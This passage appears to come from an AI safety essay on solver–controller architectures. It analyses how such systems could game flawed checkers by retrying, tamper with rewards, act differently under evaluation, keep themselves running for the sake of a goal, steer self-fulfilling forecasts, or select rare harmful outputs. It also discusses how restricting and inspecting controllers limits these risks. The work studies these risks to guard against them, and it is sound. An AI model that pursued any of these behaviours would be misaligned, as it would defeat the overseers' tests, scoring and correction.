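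Planned self-preservation doesn't strictly require an "I" either. Suppose a planner's goal is a finished proof, and it knows that server 7 needs ten more hours to produce one. The planner has a reason to keep server 7 running whether or not it knows that it runs there too. A controller is in the same position with its solver. If the controller's training rewards finished proofs and it can extend time limits, it may learn to extend them routinely. Removing its ability to extend them would prevent this more reliably than removing its self-knowledge. The controller in *MetaCtrl*, for instance, can give only four orders, none of which gives the solver more time.

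A system can know about itself without wanting to survive. In the comments on *Tools want to become agents*, one commenter points out that a tool without self-knowledge could devise a plan that accidentally destroys it. Another replies that being aware of one's own workings isn't the same as having goals. Both points seem right, and the first describes a real danger of leaving out the self-model. For example, a coding system that has to free up disk space should know which files it is running from so that it doesn't delete them.

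Behaving differently under test more plausibly requires self-location, at least when it is deliberate. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that language models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. A solver with no self-model couldn't do this deliberately, because it would have to judge that it is itself the system being evaluated, much as the amnesiac in the library had to work out who he was.

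But a pair of modules could also behave differently under test because of a learned response to how problems are presented. If developers train a controller on problems laid out like exam questions, it may learn to make the solver check more when it detects that layout and hurry otherwise. The system would then be more careful in tests than in ordinary use, although neither module represents that a test is taking place. Hiding facts about deployment wouldn't prevent this. It should be easier to catch than deliberate deception, because testers could change the layout and nothing in the system would be looking for other signs of a test.

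### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even a system that only makes predictions poses the danger of steering the world through its answers. Rubi and Johannes give the example of a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, so either prediction comes true. Since several forecasts could be correct, something has to determine which one the oracle gives.

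Suppose the oracle can announce a 10%, 50% or 90% chance that the market will rise, and traders react in a way that makes whichever figure it announces correct. All three forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the expected squared error is 0.25 for the 50% forecast and 0.09 for the other two. An oracle that chose its answers for expected accuracy would therefore avoid 50% and push the market strongly up or down. On larger questions, Rubi and Johannes worry that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which humans are dead or under an AI's control.

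Rubi and Johannes call an oracle *consequence-blind* if it ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing it. An oracle could be consequence-blind because it doesn't know that it exists. However, a system made of consequence-blind parts may not be consequence-blind as a whole. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies whose oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will see its own forecast but knows that people will see the other's.

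For example, suppose a published forecast of x moves the price to 50 + x/2. If one oracle forecasts 60, the other should predict 80. Given 80, the first should predict 90, and the sequence continues through 95 towards 100, where the forecast makes itself true. Neither oracle took account of its own influence, but together they reached the self-fulfilling forecast. This example has only one such forecast, but if there were several, as in the stock market, the pair could end up at a harmful one.

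Something similar could happen between a solver and a controller. The solver might propose the 10%, 50% and 90% forecasts without regard to their effects, but a controller trained on the accuracy of past releases would learn to release the extreme ones. Bengio and colleagues anticipate the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts and give it to the scaffold, which has to use explicit criteria. The choice still affects the world, but people can audit the criteria. A learned controller would lose that advantage because its criteria would be in its parameters.

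### Gaming the scorer

A system games its scorer when it gets a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. This can happen even if neither module has any self-knowledge. Suppose a controller can only retry or stop, and an automatic checker accepts 5% of wrong answers. On a problem the solver can't solve, one attempt has a 5% chance of passing. With fifty independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If the controller's reward depends on passing the checker, it will learn to keep retrying.

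The solver here only writes answers, and the controller only has to have learned that more attempts lead to more passes. It doesn't have to represent the checker's flaw, let alone represent itself as the system being checked. A better checker would help far more than removing a self-model. The Lean system is less exposed to this problem because a compiler checks every step of its proofs.

Reward tampering, in which a system takes control of the mechanism that scores it, is a more extreme case. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues cited a result that, where tampering is feasible, a system's best strategy for maximising reward is to tamper and then preserve itself. They also noted that a leading developer had seen a model make unsuccessful attempts at tampering. To plan tampering, a system would need to know where its score comes from and what changes it. This is knowledge about the system's situation,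 though it could again be in the third person.

A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that tampering might not need a plan, giving the example of a program that only tries to fill its memory with zeros. It stumbles on a security flaw that lets it write to other programs' memory, then finds that certain network messages bring back more zeros, and eventually disables the internet without ever knowing what it is doing in the outside world. Byrnes thought this sort of accident was much easier to control than a deliberate search for ways to affect the world. That seems right for the catastrophic version, which needs a long run of luck, but it is less reassuring about the flawed checker, because the controller can try as many times as its budget allows.

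### What a small controller makes easier

Even where the separation doesn't remove a danger, it helps by putting many of the decisions about thinking in the controller. If the controller is small, people can inspect and restrict it.

Developers can test a small controller without the solver, for example by running it on thousands of recorded reasoning traces and counting the instructions it gives. The Lean controller uses three inputs, so they could plot its decision for every realistic combination of values. However, recordings contain only situations that arose under earlier instructions. When the two modules run together, the controller's instructions change what the solver writes and therefore what the controller reads next. Testing the controller separately can find faults in it but can't rule out faults that appear when the modules run together.

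Limiting the controller's actions seems more valuable. A choice among four orders carries at most two bits of information, so thirty choices carry at most 60 bits. That leaves a controller little room to pass the solver a plan of its own, whereas free-form instructions have no such limit.

But a controller can achieve a lot just by selecting among the solver's answers. Suppose the solver produces a certain harmful answer once in a thousand attempts. A controller that can only accept or reject answers, and rejects all but that one, would have about a 95% chance of getting it within 3,000 attempts. Bengio and colleagues argue that reliably producing a rare outcome requires a signal of how close the system is to it, which is why they withhold such signals from the Predictor's training. A controller that selects answers by their results can reintroduce that signal while the solver runs. Limiting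 the number of attempts is therefore as important as limiting the kinds of orders the controller can give.

Designers can also withhold facts about deployment from the controller. A stopping rule doesn't need the date, the user's identity or the purpose of the task, and if it receives only numbers, it has almost no information about its situation. Withholding these facts is much harder if the controller reads the solver's text, because the solver may quote the user or remark that a question looks like a test. A controller that started as a language model will also have learned many facts about language models before it is paired with a solver.

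In principle, an inspector could also reconstruct a controller's solver model from its choices, as Richens and colleagues did for agents with many goals, but few controllers meet the conditions this requires. Even a perfect reconstruction would describe what the controller expects of the solver but not what the controller is trying to achieve, which matters more for most of the dangers in the table.

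All these advantages shrink as the controller gets stronger. Meta's Meta-Reasoning Agent used frontier models as controllers, which are no easier to inspect than frontier solvers. When the same model fills both roles, withholding a fact from one role's prompt doesn't remove it from the shared weights. Rewards for outcomes also shape the controller just as they would shape a solver. The reward in *MetaCtrl* depended on the correctness and length of the final answer, so the controller would have learned to exploit any weakness in how the experimenters judged correctness. This probably did little harm with four orders and mathematics problems that have known answers, but the same training would be riskier with more powerful orders and a worse scorer.

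### One agent in two parts

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern, 2016) argues that using AI only as a tool that gives people information won't last as a safety measure, because a less restricted system will perform better. The same argument applies to restrictions on the controller.

The economic part of the argument is that people want results more than advice, and that a person who approves every step slows the system down. If human approval takes half the total time, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed. The same limit applies to a design in which someone approves each of the controller's orders.

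Less obviously, acting also makes a system better at thinking. A program can treat its own computation as a series of actions, choosing which parts of the input to examine and how long to work on each. It can also choose which data to learn from or what to look up. Programs that make these choices well get better results from the same amount of computation. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, first learned to predict moves from human games. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that the human games never reached.

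Gwern argues that a tool that never chooses its own computations will lose to one that does. Rational metareasoning starts from the same observation, and a designer who adds a controller has accepted it. The solver may still be a pure tool, but the solver and controller together choose what to do next according to expected gain, which is the feature of agents that Gwern means.

Gwern adds that there is no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only layers that the algorithm can model and control to different degrees. The solver is the controller's nearest layer. If the solver only writes proofs, the controller's influence mostly ends with the proofs. If the solver is a coding agent, as in Meta's programming tasks, an order to continue means more changes to real files. The controller acts on the world through the solver, even though the orders it can give look harmless.

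Gwern argues that agents are at least as good as tools because an agent could always decline to act and so match the tool. Gwern acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The experiments with controllers suggest that this assumption can fail. Giving the *MetaCtrl* controller a fifth order made it worse on every benchmark tested, and the Meta-Reasoning Agent's more elaborate deliberation hurt its performance when the budget was small. A restricted controller can therefore be better for some tasks. Gwern's argument is strongest for long, open-ended work, where a controller needs many possible responses and restrictions are likely to hurt performance most.

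### Self-monitoring as a safety feature

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view, that a system should know more about itself. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, they argue that current AI systems have too little metacognition and are less safe as a result. They think the main risk for now is that systems people rely on will fail, as with incompetent tax advice or a badly made surgical robot. A system with well-calibrated confidence could concentrate on the most likely errors, and a suitable self-model would help it anticipate its own failures. By continually monitoring its performance, it could also recognise when it had entered a high-risk situation.

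A small example shows how much such knowledge can help. Suppose an argument has twenty steps, of which four each have a 10% chance of being wrong and the other sixteen each have a 1% chance. The whole argument is right with probability 0.56. If there is time to check and repair only four steps, choosing them at random raises this to about 0.63 on average. If the solver can point out the four doubtful steps, repairing those raises it to 0.85. A controller without access to the solver's doubts would have to find those steps itself or check many more.

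The case from honesty is similar. A model can't report a gap in its knowledge that it doesn't detect, and Johnson and colleagues note that language models often invent an answer instead of reporting that they lack one. It is less clear that self-monitoring would make a model's explanations honest. Johnson and colleagues describe two theories of how people explain their own thinking. People may observe their reasons and report them, or they may see what they did and infer a plausible story. If the second theory also holds for machines, better metacognition might make their explanations more useful without making them more faithful to the underlying process.

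Their article is an opinion piece and reports no experiments on whether self-monitoring makes a system safer. Self-monitoring could also help a system with bad aims. The dangerous Predictor that Bengio and colleagues fear would have to give many false reassurances consistent with one another and with a cover story. Remembering its earlier answers would make this easier, which is one reason their own Predictor keeps no memory between queries.

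Yoshua Bengio is an author of both papers, and their positions are more compatible than they first appear. Johnson and colleagues allow for monitoring outside the solver. They suggest separate controller modules and independent auditors that criticise a model's output, as well as checkpoints within the model that pause it when its confidence drops. A controller could therefore do much of the self-monitoring they want, with the solver supplying little beyond its answers. The experiments on privileged access suggest that this would usually work almost as well.

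Catching errors also takes mostly different self-knowledge from what the deliberate dangers require. To flag a doubtful step, a solver needs a signal of its confidence in that step. It doesn't need to know who developed it, whether the present task is a test or what would cause someone to shut it down. A designer who can't remove the self-model completely could therefore keep the confidence signal and withhold as much of the rest as possible. The solver might still learn some of what was withheld, but it would have to infer it from its prompt.
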